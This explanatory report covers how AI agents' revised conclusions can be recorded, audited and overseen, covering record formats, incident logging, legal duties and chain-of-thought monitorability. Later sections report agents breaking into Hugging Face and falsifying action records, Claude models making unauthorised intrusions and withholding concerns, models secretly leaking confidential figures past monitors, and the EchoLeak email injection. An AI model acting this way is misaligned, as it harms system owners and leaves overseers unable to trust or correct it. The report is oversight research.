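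Rerunning the system without the withdrawn premise has a different problem, since the output varies from run to run. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had Claude Sonnet build a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts and summaries that an agent can use as memory, from 300 abstracts of cancer research, including 61 from papers since retracted. Leaving out those 61 changed 6,248 items in the graph. But two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, so comparing builds can't show which changes came from the retractions. Repeated reruns can still test one suspected link at a time, as in counterfactual replay, but to have a full set of links, the system must record them when it creates each item.

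Some memory systems try to infer the links later. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) recovers them from the conversation, and *PACMI* (2026) uses a language model, constrained by fixed rules, to judge how new evidence bears on stored memories. These inferences can be wrong, so *TRACE* (2026), a system for groups of agents, first flags a broad set of possible conflicts and then checks each against the original observations. For example, a later conversation about train travel should not cancel an itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old one.

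### TRACE, field by field

Another, unrelated proposal called *TRACE* ("Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence"; Chang and Chang, 2026) is a format for recording why a system accepted a claim. It defines 33 fields, plus ten more for claims about cause and effect. The main fields could apply to the first conclusion in the delivery case as follows.

| Purpose | Main fields | Possible entry before the agent finds the clause |
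| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | `claim_text`, `claim_type` | The delivery was on time; a legal claim |
| Type of reasoning | `reasoning_family`, `argument_scheme` | Applying a contract rule to dates |
| Evidence | `premises`, `evidence`, `source_credibility` | Due 31 March; dispatched 28 March, according to the supplier |
| Hidden assumption | `warrants`, `role_states` | "Delivery" means dispatch; reconstructed, not stated |
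| Tests | `criticisms`, `defeaters`, `failed_gates` | Does the contract define "delivery"? No answer yet |
| What is missing | `missing`, `repair` | The contract's definition; search the contract |
| Verdict | `final_status` | Defer |
| Revision history | `revision_history` | Empty for now |
| Use | `consumer_actions` | Payment on hold |

The warrant field is especially useful for auditing interpretations. A warrant is the step that connects the evidence to the claim, and people often leave it unstated. Here the warrant is that "delivery" means dispatch. Marking it as "reconstructed" shows that whoever wrote the record had to supply the warrant, which is a good reason to check the contract before paying.

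The format requires "no durable state change without a TRACE record". A system may not save a memory, approve a plan or update an obligation until a record with a verdict exists. Nobody may edit a stored record. A correction is a new record that links to the old one, so an auditor can still see the earlier reading. If a record is incomplete or unreadable, the program that receives it must withhold the action. Even a favourable verdict does not authorise the action, because that program or a person still decides whether to proceed.

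Chang and Chang illustrate the rule with an invented flood rescue. A forecast gives a boat's northern route a success value of 0.92, but the record also shows that conditions are far from those the forecasting model can handle. The verdict is "defer", and the record lists the missing observation. A drone then finds debris in the channel. A second record marks the route as rejected and links to the first, and the system cancels only the plans that relied on the northern channel.

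When a premise fails after the system has saved a claim that depends on it, the system queues a new audit of every record that cites the premise. This applies the idea behind truth maintenance. The format has no separate field for dependents, so the system has to find them through each record's `provenance` field, and a missing citation would hide a dependent claim.

Chang and Chang accept that the scores in a record measure compliance with a declared policy, not the quality of the reasoning. The automatic checks test whether the fields are consistent, and a model that invented its evidence could pass them all. Their paper is a specification with no experimental results. They propose a test in which two identical agents work for several weeks, one required to write a record before saving anything to memory and the other free to save without one. If the first agent does no better, Chang and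 Chang would regard the format as "an archive, not an instrument". No results from this test seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the case for TRACE still rests on its design.

### Keeping intermediate work up to date

Rosen and Rosen, of the company ThruWire, focus more on the documents a system produces on the way to an answer than on individual arguments. These documents, which they call intermediate artifacts, include evidence tables, decision criteria and plans. Each has an identity, a role, a status such as "active" or "superseded", a list of the artifacts it depends on, and a link to any version it replaced.

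They distinguish two kinds of update. An additive update puts something new, such as a second scenario, beside the existing work. A superseding update replaces an earlier version, which stays in the history. In their example, a system is drafting advice on expanding telehealth when someone adds the requirement that the first year not increase the budget. The new criteria supersede the old ones, and the system rebuilds the plan, the recommendation and the final memo. It leaves the evidence summary alone because the evidence hasn't changed.

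Each artifact is also current only within a certain scope. In the delivery case, "delivery means receipt" should replace the old reading for every order under the same contract, but not for orders from a different supplier whose contract defines delivery as dispatch.

Rosen and Rosen propose nine criteria for evaluating the state a system leaves behind. They include whether final claims can be traced to their sources, whether outdated work is still marked as current, and whether unrelated work survives a revision. They also suggest ways to measure some of these. If G is the set of items that should change and R is the set the system revised, then

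precision = |R ∩ G| / |R| and recall = |R ∩ G| / |G|.

Suppose four items should change in the delivery case: the reading, the finding of "on time", the penalty and a saved note. A system revises the first three, misses the note and needlessly rewrites the receipt date. Its precision and recall are both 3/4, although it would get full marks on a test of the final answer.

This proposal also lacks experimental results. It warns that two versions may both remain active by mistake, that too many small artifacts can make review harder, and that a carefully versioned artifact can still be wrong. It doesn't recommend the system for short, disposable tasks. For longer work, the system complements TRACE, which stores the grounds for accepting a claim but gives less detail about which version is current and what to rebuild.

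### A record for the late delivery

In the version of the case where the agent saved a note and paid in full before it found the clause, a revision record based on both proposals could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | All orders under this contract |
| Old reading | "Delivery" means dispatch; an assumption with no source |
| New reading | "Delivery" means receipt by the buyer; source: the contract's definition |
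| Trigger | A file search returned the definition after the payment |
| Withdrawn conclusions | The goods were on time; the penalty is zero |
| Unchanged facts | Price, penalty rate, due date, dispatch date and receipt date |
| New conclusions | Three days late; penalty of 1,000 euros |
| Dependents | The note in memory; the payment of 50,000 euros |
| Actions to undo | Replace the note; recover 1,000 euros from the supplier |
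| Open checks | Has the money arrived? Did the agent misread other orders? |
| Supporting material | Contract version, model version and positions in the logs |

An auditor can use the trigger to check when the clause arrived, and the list of unchanged facts to check whether the agent gave up more than necessary. The record includes open checks because *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping unresolved checks from earlier revisions, along with the source, version and reason for each claim.

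To include silent revisions, the software should create a record whenever a conclusion changes, not only when the trace announces a change.

### What incident investigators need

A revision record is a summary, so investigators need the underlying material to check it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the possible causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors include training and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors include unclear tasks, faulty tools and misleading documents. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly; the term does not assume that the agent thinks as a person does. If the agent had a relevant clause from the start and overlooked it, that would be a cognitive error. If a broken search tool never returned the clause, the main cause would be contextual.

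To tell such causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep three kinds of information:

- Activity logs should include the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including reasoning traces, with timestamps and identifiers.
- System documentation should include the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and a log of changes to the training and software.
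- Tool information should include errors, permissions and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

In the delivery case, the state of the payment tool would show whether the agent could still have cancelled the transfer when it found the clause. The settings and versions would help investigators rerun the case.

In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Without these logs, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a genuine request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The reasoning trace might help to settle this, though they note that traces are not always faithful.

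Rosen and Rosen, by contrast, don't want systems to treat raw reasoning as maintained state. Both positions make sense, because an investigator may need a trace that contains abandoned ideas, but a later agent shouldn't read those ideas as current facts.

### Can a model write its own record?

A record that a model writes may be as unfaithful as the model's trace. Choudhary tested this on the knowledge graph by having the model write a "receipt" for each item when creating it. A receipt lists one or more sets of source statements, each supposedly enough to support the item on its own. When someone withdraws a source, software keeps the item only if at least one set contains no withdrawn source.

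To check the receipts, Choudhary removed sources, showed the model the remaining evidence, and asked it five times whether it would reach the same conclusion. An item counted as supported if at least four of the five replies were yes, unsupported if at most one was, and undecided otherwise. The table shows how often the receipts agreed with this test, excluding undecided items.

| What the receipt covers | After removing retracted papers | After removing one type of relation |
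| --- | --- | --- |
| A merger of two entries for the same thing | 68% | 85% |
| A whole summary, with one flat list of sources | 33% | 36% |
| One sentence of a summary | 100% | 88% |

The flat lists failed largely because of their format. The prompt asked for the facts behind each sentence, but the software treated each set of facts as enough to support the whole summary, so one sentence that still had support could keep several unsupported ones in the summary. Most of the errors disappeared when each sentence had its own receipt. A revision record should likewise give separate grounds for "the goods were late" and "the penalty is 1,000 euros".

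Some of these percentages rest on few cases, and the 33% comes from only six decided summaries. The test also measures whether the model would repeat its conclusion, which it might do from general knowledge even when the remaining sources don't support it. When Choudhary used a second model as the judge, mergers again ranked above flat summaries, but human reviewers would be needed to check whether the sources support the claims.

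Even imperfect receipts helped. With the real retractions, deleting only the facts taken directly from the withdrawn papers reduced the share of searches that returned unsupported material from 32.2% to 28.0%. Using the receipts, but distrusting those for whole summaries, reduced it to below 1%.

A company can also rely less on the model's own account by having ordinary software record which file the agent opened, when the clause arrived and when the payment went out. The model then has to supply only its interpretations and the reasons for them, and an auditor can test the important ones by rerunning the model with changed evidence.

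### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Writing detailed records takes computation as well as storage. Chang and Chang propose to limit the computation by running a quick check on every passage, a fuller analysis on passages that contain an argument, and a debate between models only when the stakes justify it. As an illustration, if 10% of passages contained an argument and 5% of those went to debate, the most computation-heavy stage would run on 0.5% of passages. The saving would depend on the quick check finding the arguments that matter.

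Full logs can contain personal data, confidential contracts and the developer's own software. Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about liability may discourage companies from documenting incidents at all. They suggest redacting the logs in ordinary incident reports and giving investigators fuller access when an incident is serious enough. For proprietary models and code, this could mean that investigators inspect them on the developer's premises.

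Retention periods may also be too short. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic let approved customers opt out of retention entirely. An accountant who found the overpayment at the end of the quarter could be too late to obtain the model's logs.

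Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation begins, and store logs longer for agents in riskier settings, such as those that make purchases. A short revision record would cost less to store and could leave out most personal data. But nobody can check the record against the logs after a company deletes them, so if a payment is disputed, the company should keep both until the dispute is over.

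## Who answers for a conclusion that was revised?

Suppose the supplier in the delivery case refuses to return the 1,000 euros. An investigator can establish from the logs that the agent took "delivery" to mean dispatch, saved the result as "on time" and released the payment before it found the contract's definition. This is causal attribution, which means identifying the steps, inputs and design choices that produced a conclusion. Responsibility is a separate question of which person or organisation must explain the conclusion, correct it and compensate anyone who lost by it.

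### From causes to responsibility

The three kinds of cause that Ezell and colleagues distinguish can form a chain. In the delivery case, the misreading comes last, and a faulty search tool and training that rewarded quick answers could both have contributed to it. A different party would need to fix each of these earlier causes.

Some causes fit more than one category. A badly chosen training reward is part of the system, but it also expresses the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category helps most in finding a fix. That works for prevention, but it is a poor way to decide who bears a loss, because the party best placed to prevent the next error may not be at fault for this one.

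Even the developer may be unable to identify the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, might have caused the problem in combination. The company could be held responsible without a firmer diagnosis because it had released the update and could withdraw it.

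### What each party could see and change

In the delivery case, knowledge and control might be divided as follows. The deployer is the company that put the agent to work.

| Party | Could see | Could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Training, test results and usually the full reasoning trace | The model, and how much of the trace customers receive |
| Deployer | The contract, the agent's notes and the tool settings | Which documents the agent must check, and its payment limits |
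| Reviewer who approves payments | Whatever the approval screen displays | Whether this payment goes out |
| User who asked about the penalty | The question and the answer | The wording of the request, and whether to rely on the answer |

The reviewer is the easiest person to blame but may have had the least chance to catch the error. If the screen showed only "Delivered on time: pay 50,000 euros?", nothing on it pointed to the misreading. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the power to take it. Poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without that power, and so creates an illusion of human control. Adding "assumes delivery means dispatch; contract not checked" to the screen would have given the reviewer a real chance to stop the payment.

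Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs, as the reviewer could. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns over many cases and change the system, for example after staff notice that the agent often assumes dispatch dates. Compliance oversight is the enforcement of legal and contractual duties. The framework is conceptual, so it helps a company assign these jobs but doesn't show how much harm each layer prevents.

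A single approval step can't handle revisions made after it. The reviewer approved a payment based on the agent's conclusion "on time", which the agent later abandoned. Unless the software notifies the reviewer of the change, the approval stays on file even though its basis is gone. The deployer is the obvious party to build that notification, because it controls both the agent's connections and the approval process.

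### Five questions for an interpretation

Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, proposes a test for whether anyone really answers for an interpretation. Jing is mainly concerned with scholarship produced with generative AI. A historical report can have genuine citations and pass every factual check, yet merely repeat another scholar's causal judgment without addressing the evidence against it. Jing argues that such a report should not be credited as an established interpretation unless five questions can be answered from the public record. These questions adapt easily to a business decision.

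| Question | Possible answer for the revised penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Who put the judgment forward? | The buyer's accounts department, using an agent |
| What reasons support it? | The contract's definition and the warehouse receipt |
| What evidence could change it? | An agreed extension, or proof of earlier receipt |
| When would it be downgraded or withdrawn? | As soon as the department verifies such evidence |
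| Who bears the consequences? | The buyer, which would have to drop its claim and repay any money recovered |

A signature or a model's name is not enough to answer the first question. Several people and institutions may share responsibility, but outsiders must be able to tell who maintains which judgment. Jing also separates answerability, having to give reasons and respond to objections, from accountability, which requires an arrangement that can enforce correction and consequences. For example, a help desk that explains the payment but can't reverse it provides answerability without accountability.

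Jing acknowledges that a judgment can satisfy these conditions and still be wrong, and that institutions may meet them only as a formality. Jing's argument is conceptual. Jing doesn't test whether the five questions lead people to catch more errors, and explicitly leaves aside liability for accidents and harm. A historian can keep a conclusion provisional for years, but an accounts department has to pay by the due date, and a bank transfer can't be provisional in the same way.

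The number of interpretations is another obstacle. An agent may form hundreds in a day, and answering five questions about each would take longer than the work itself. A workable rule would require answers only when an interpretation enters lasting memory, passes to another person or system, or triggers an action. Chang and Chang's TRACE format similarly requires a record before any lasting change.

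### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring or assessing a person's creditworthiness, and some AI in regulated products. An agent that checks a supplier's invoice would probably fall outside this category, so the contract and ordinary liability law would settle the dispute over the 1,000 euros. The Act would matter for a hiring system that first took "five years' experience" to mean paid work, rejected an applicant, and later also counted voluntary work.

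| Duty | Who must act | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider, usually the developer | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to risks and monitoring |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for logs they control | Keep them for at least six months, unless other law sets a different rule |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Let competent people interpret, disregard or override outputs and stop the system |
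| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | Tell an adversely affected person the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, or sooner in the gravest cases |

None of these articles expressly requires anyone to keep a reasoning trace or a history of revisions. Article 12 refers to "events", and a provider could argue that logging tool calls and outputs is enough. An authority might answer that a change of interpretation is an event relevant to risk, at least when the system has already acted on the old interpretation. The right to an explanation comes closer to requiring such a record, because the interpretation of "experience" could be a main element of the rejection. But the deployer would have to explain only its decision, not every interpretation the system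 tried along the way.

The incident rules could bring interim reasoning into an investigation if it still exists. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the system as evidence, but doesn't help investigators recover a reasoning trace that the provider never stored.

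The timetable is less settled than the duties. Under the 2024 text, most high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The rights to explanation and the incident duties in the table depend on the same high-risk classification. The original dates may no longer apply, so a company should take its dates from the current consolidated text.

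Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A draft of the accompanying code of practice called for an account of the chain of events and an analysis of root causes. Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the EU had not yet explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information it should use.

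California has a narrower rule for frontier developers, which train the largest models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovery. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deciding whether a model deceived anyone may well require examining its reasoning, but the statute doesn't require developers to log it.

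### Reviewing official decisions

Public bodies face stricter requirements to give reasons for their decisions than most companies. In the United States, agencies must generally justify their decisions on an administrative record, which courts can examine. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that courts often check the paperwork instead of the substance. Judges rarely have the expertise to decide whether a technical decision is correct, so they ask whether it is plausible and followed the right procedure. The procedures have also become hard to follow. A recent revision of the US limit on fine-particle pollution changed one number, but it took three years and involved 700,000 comments.

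Caputo wants government to be "scrutable", meaning that outsiders should be able to understand the evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision, and identify the official or institution responsible for it. An agency could meet only the first requirement if it published an excellent account of how a model reached its recommendation without making clear who decided to follow it.

Caputo proposes that agencies using AI keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against established standards. Much of this work would carry over from one decision to the next, so oversight costs could grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

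Caputo claims, more speculatively, that inspectable AI could eventually allow fuller review of a decision's substance than is possible with human officials. The claim has some merit because an auditor can rerun a stored model from the same starting point with one fact changed, which a court can't do with an official. Repeating this across many cases could reveal whether an irrelevant fact affected the outcome.

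The claim depends on better methods than auditors now have. Traces can omit what influenced an answer, and a probe can predict a conclusion without explaining it. A rerun tests only the model, but the decision may have depended on an official who edited the model's recommendation. Deference to audits could recreate the problem Caputo describes if judges who can't assess an audit check only that the agency obtained one. Caputo presents the fuller review as a future possibility, separate from the dossier and audit rules. That separation is wise because those rules could use existing technology and don't depend on the fuller review.

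### Reconstructing reasoning after an incident

An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows in practice how hard it is to reconstruct what AI systems were thinking. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

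They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including how the agents' reasoning evolved during the incident. The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises, but after they raised problems with the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied a broader, overlapping set, bringing the total to about 1,300. All the transcripts contained the raw reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

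Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their data was by taking 100 random messages between agents and looking for the action behind each. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct those too. Agents had falsified some of the action records, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

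Many agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, and much of what they did followed from that belief. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such grader. Access to the agents' reasoning was useful because this apparently mistaken belief would have been much harder to infer from a list of their actions alone.

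Wijk and colleagues had to revise their own interpretations too. They first thought a recurring label in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was usually an agent's name. If they had had only two days and the original transcripts, they might have published that misreading.

#### A model as analyst

Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing credits, worth about $400,000, but did not pay for the assessment. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

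GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. Using a different company's model for part of the work would have been a useful check, because it might have made different errors. The investigators still had good reason to use a model, because they didn't have time to read most of the material themselves.

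#### How independent was it?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations of raw reasoning to thirty, although the private version had more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also disclose that wanting to keep good relations with AI companies and avoid discouraging future cooperation affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

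These terms are the main reason for criticism. OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose which dates the investigation covered, supplied the evidence, controlled access and could redact the result. An investigator who needs the company's permission to examine future incidents has an incentive to soften criticism of this one. But OpenAI twice extended the visits in response to complaints about the data, and the report describes its own weaknesses in unusual detail. The report is better evidence than a company's own account, but weaker than an inquiry by a body that can demand documents and publish without permission.

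On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, which includes examining how an agent's reasoning evolved and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The investigation at OpenAI covered only part of what METR proposed.

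| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Run every model involved | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Origins in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

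The missing model matters most for questions about reasoning, because without it the investigators could read what an agent wrote but couldn't change a piece of evidence and see whether the agent would have acted differently. An agreement between Anthropic and METR on a separate set of incidents is broader in some respects. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

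### Confusion or intent?

Those incidents show how easily an investigator can misjudge a model's state of mind. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly referred to the outside systems as simulated in their reasoning. It later withdrew that account, and now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Anthropic accepts that it should not have inferred so much about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

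The most detailed evidence comes from Claude Mythos 5, where Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1% of actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies had to answer the question directly and weren't given the instruction that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation.

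Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to a harmful plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The figure fell to roughly 15% within a couple of hundred actions and later to almost zero, although the model kept seeing signs that the systems were real. It jumped to about 40% after software compacted the model's context a second time. The model's interpretation therefore seems to have depended on its earlier text as well as on the evidence.

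A better test of confusion is to change the evidence and watch the behaviour. If a model acts only because it mistakenly thinks a system is simulated, convincing it otherwise should make it stop. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model revised its stated interpretation without changing how often it made the decision that supposedly depended on it.

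That result is evidence against simple confusion, but it doesn't establish deliberate deceit. When Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, no run continued with its original approach, though 22% looked for a simulated way to carry out the same step. So the model's view of its situation had some influence on its behavior. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the question came as a private note (27% of answers, compared with 13%), which suggests it sometimes withheld concerns. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

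The other models' behaviour has different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a mistaken assumption explains more of its behaviour, even if failing to check was reckless. An internal research model wrongly decided that it was in a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, however, it usually continued, so one good correction in a transcript is weak evidence that the system would make it again.

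All of these tests have limits. The wording of a question changed the answers, and a model may not respond to an edited transcript as it would to the original situation. Anthropic was also investigating its own product and relied heavily on language models to grade the results. Removing a source of confusion can falsely reassure investigators, because an edit that stops the behaviour in one setting doesn't rule out another motive elsewhere. Investigators need several edits that distinguish between the explanations, preferably chosen before they see the results.

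Automated monitors can make the same mistake as human readers. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's analysis agents similarly adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying. A monitor should therefore also judge the actions and tool results without the model's explanation.

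In the delivery case, an auditor could rerun the agent with the definition of "delivery" placed directly before the payment step. If the agent then withheld the 1,000 euros, the deployer could reasonably fix the problem by making the agent read the definition first. If the agent acknowledged the definition and still paid in full, a clearer prompt would probably not be enough. The deployer should then stop the agent from making payments while the developer investigates the model.

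## Can outsiders still inspect revisions in the newest models?

Most methods for finding revisions need the raw reasoning trace, and probes also need the model's activations. Outsiders rarely get either for the leading commercial models. The traces may also be getting less useful, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported in 2026 that their newest models had become harder to monitor.

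### From activations to explanations

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four tiers of access in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. The last column applies these tiers to the delivery case.

| Tier | What the auditor has | What it could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal computation | Activations | A change of reading, even if no sentence mentions it |
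| Raw trace | All the written reasoning | "Dispatch", the clause and the correction, if the model wrote them down |
| Processed trace | A summary or filtered version | Perhaps only the final reading and the clause |
| User-facing explanation | The answer and the reasons given with it | The penalty and a justification |

Anyone can get the first two tiers with an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, but for a closed model, the developer decides. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, say that developers withhold raw traces because competitors could use them to train their own models, and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman accept these reasons, so they recommend access only for qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers.

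Some outside evaluators, including the METR and Redwood investigators at OpenAI, already get raw traces, but access can be brief or uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the model for three days and could see its traces on two of them. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it had to compare some results with the older GPT-5.5.

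### What a summary can remove

Li and colleagues warn that summarising a trace may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In the delivery case, a summary might read: "The contract defines delivery as receipt, so the goods were three days late and the penalty is 1,000 euros." Every statement in it is true, but an auditor wouldn't learn that the agent first took "delivery" to mean dispatch, and would have no reason to look for a note or payment based on that interpretation.

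A summary can also make a silent revision look like a written one. If the trace moves from zero to 1,000 euros without comment, a summariser might cite the clause as the reason.

Li and colleagues did not test how often summaries omit revisions, because their experiments cover only activations and raw traces. A developer could measure this by marking the changes of conclusion in a sample of raw traces and counting how many appear in the summaries. Until someone does, a summary that shows no revision is weak evidence that the model never changed its conclusion. An auditor may learn more from the deployer's tool logs, which can show that the agent saved its note before it opened the clause.

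### Five conditions and five indicators

Davies and Bearman treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose that developers disclose one indicator for each. They chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored on criteria such as how informative each was and whether outsiders could verify it. They then audited public disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and gave all three the same ratings.

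| Condition | Indicator | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Third-party access to raw traces and details of the architecture | Partial |
| People can read it | Naturalness: a legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| It reflects the model's computation | Faithfulness: results from several kinds of test | Partial |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection: the share of harmful behaviours that escape the monitor | Partial |
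| The trace adds to what actions reveal | Uplift: the monitor's improvement when it can read the trace | Full |

The faithfulness indicator needs several tests because a trace can mislead in different ways. A model may justify an answer it had already chosen, write text that helps it compute without describing the computation, or encode information in its choice of words. Giving the model a hint and checking whether the trace mentions using it can expose an invented justification, but wouldn't reveal encoded information. To test for that, researchers reword the trace and see whether the model's performance drops.

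Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible, because each has been reported by at least one developer. Their ratings support a weaker claim, since four of the five were not fully disclosed by any developer. The uplift figures are also hard to compare because developers use different tasks and metrics. The audit covers disclosures up to mid-October 2026, before the releases of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon.

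### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's tests come from Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
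- In a process test, they ask which steps the model took on a task with few valid solutions.
- In an outcome-property test, they ask about a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score, called g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that detects 80% of the cases with the property and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the trace did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor.

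In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI released most of the datasets and the code for the score. Outsiders can therefore run many of the tests, but they can score the trace only for models whose traces they can see.

These tests do not directly measure whether revisions are visible. Suppose researchers add the clause on delivery and ask the monitor whether the clause affected the answer. If the trace contains only "delivery means receipt, so the penalty is 1,000 euros", the monitor can answer correctly even if the model first took delivery to mean dispatch. A process test comes closer to measuring visibility, but the monitor might identify the route that worked and miss one that the model abandoned. Many of the other tests are designed to detect misbehaviour, whereas misreading a contract is usually an honest mistake.

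A direct test could use forced answering to find where the model's conclusion changed, then ask a monitor to find the same places from the trace. The g-mean² formula could still score the monitor. The true positive rate would be the share of measured changes it found, and the true negative rate would be the share of unchanged stretches it left unflagged.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Most of the decrease comes from shorter traces, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produces empty or nearly empty traces more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap in monitorability between the two models narrows when both write longer traces.

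Monitors that saw the whole record also did worse with Astra in general, while monitors that saw only its actions did better. The better result is partly misleading, since both models secretly passed on confidential figures in one test and Astra scored higher because it hid them more clumsily.

In a test on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace looked independent of that opinion. This mismatch persisted in longer traces. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged using the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Auditors should therefore compare the trace with the answer, since either may mention an influence that the other omits.

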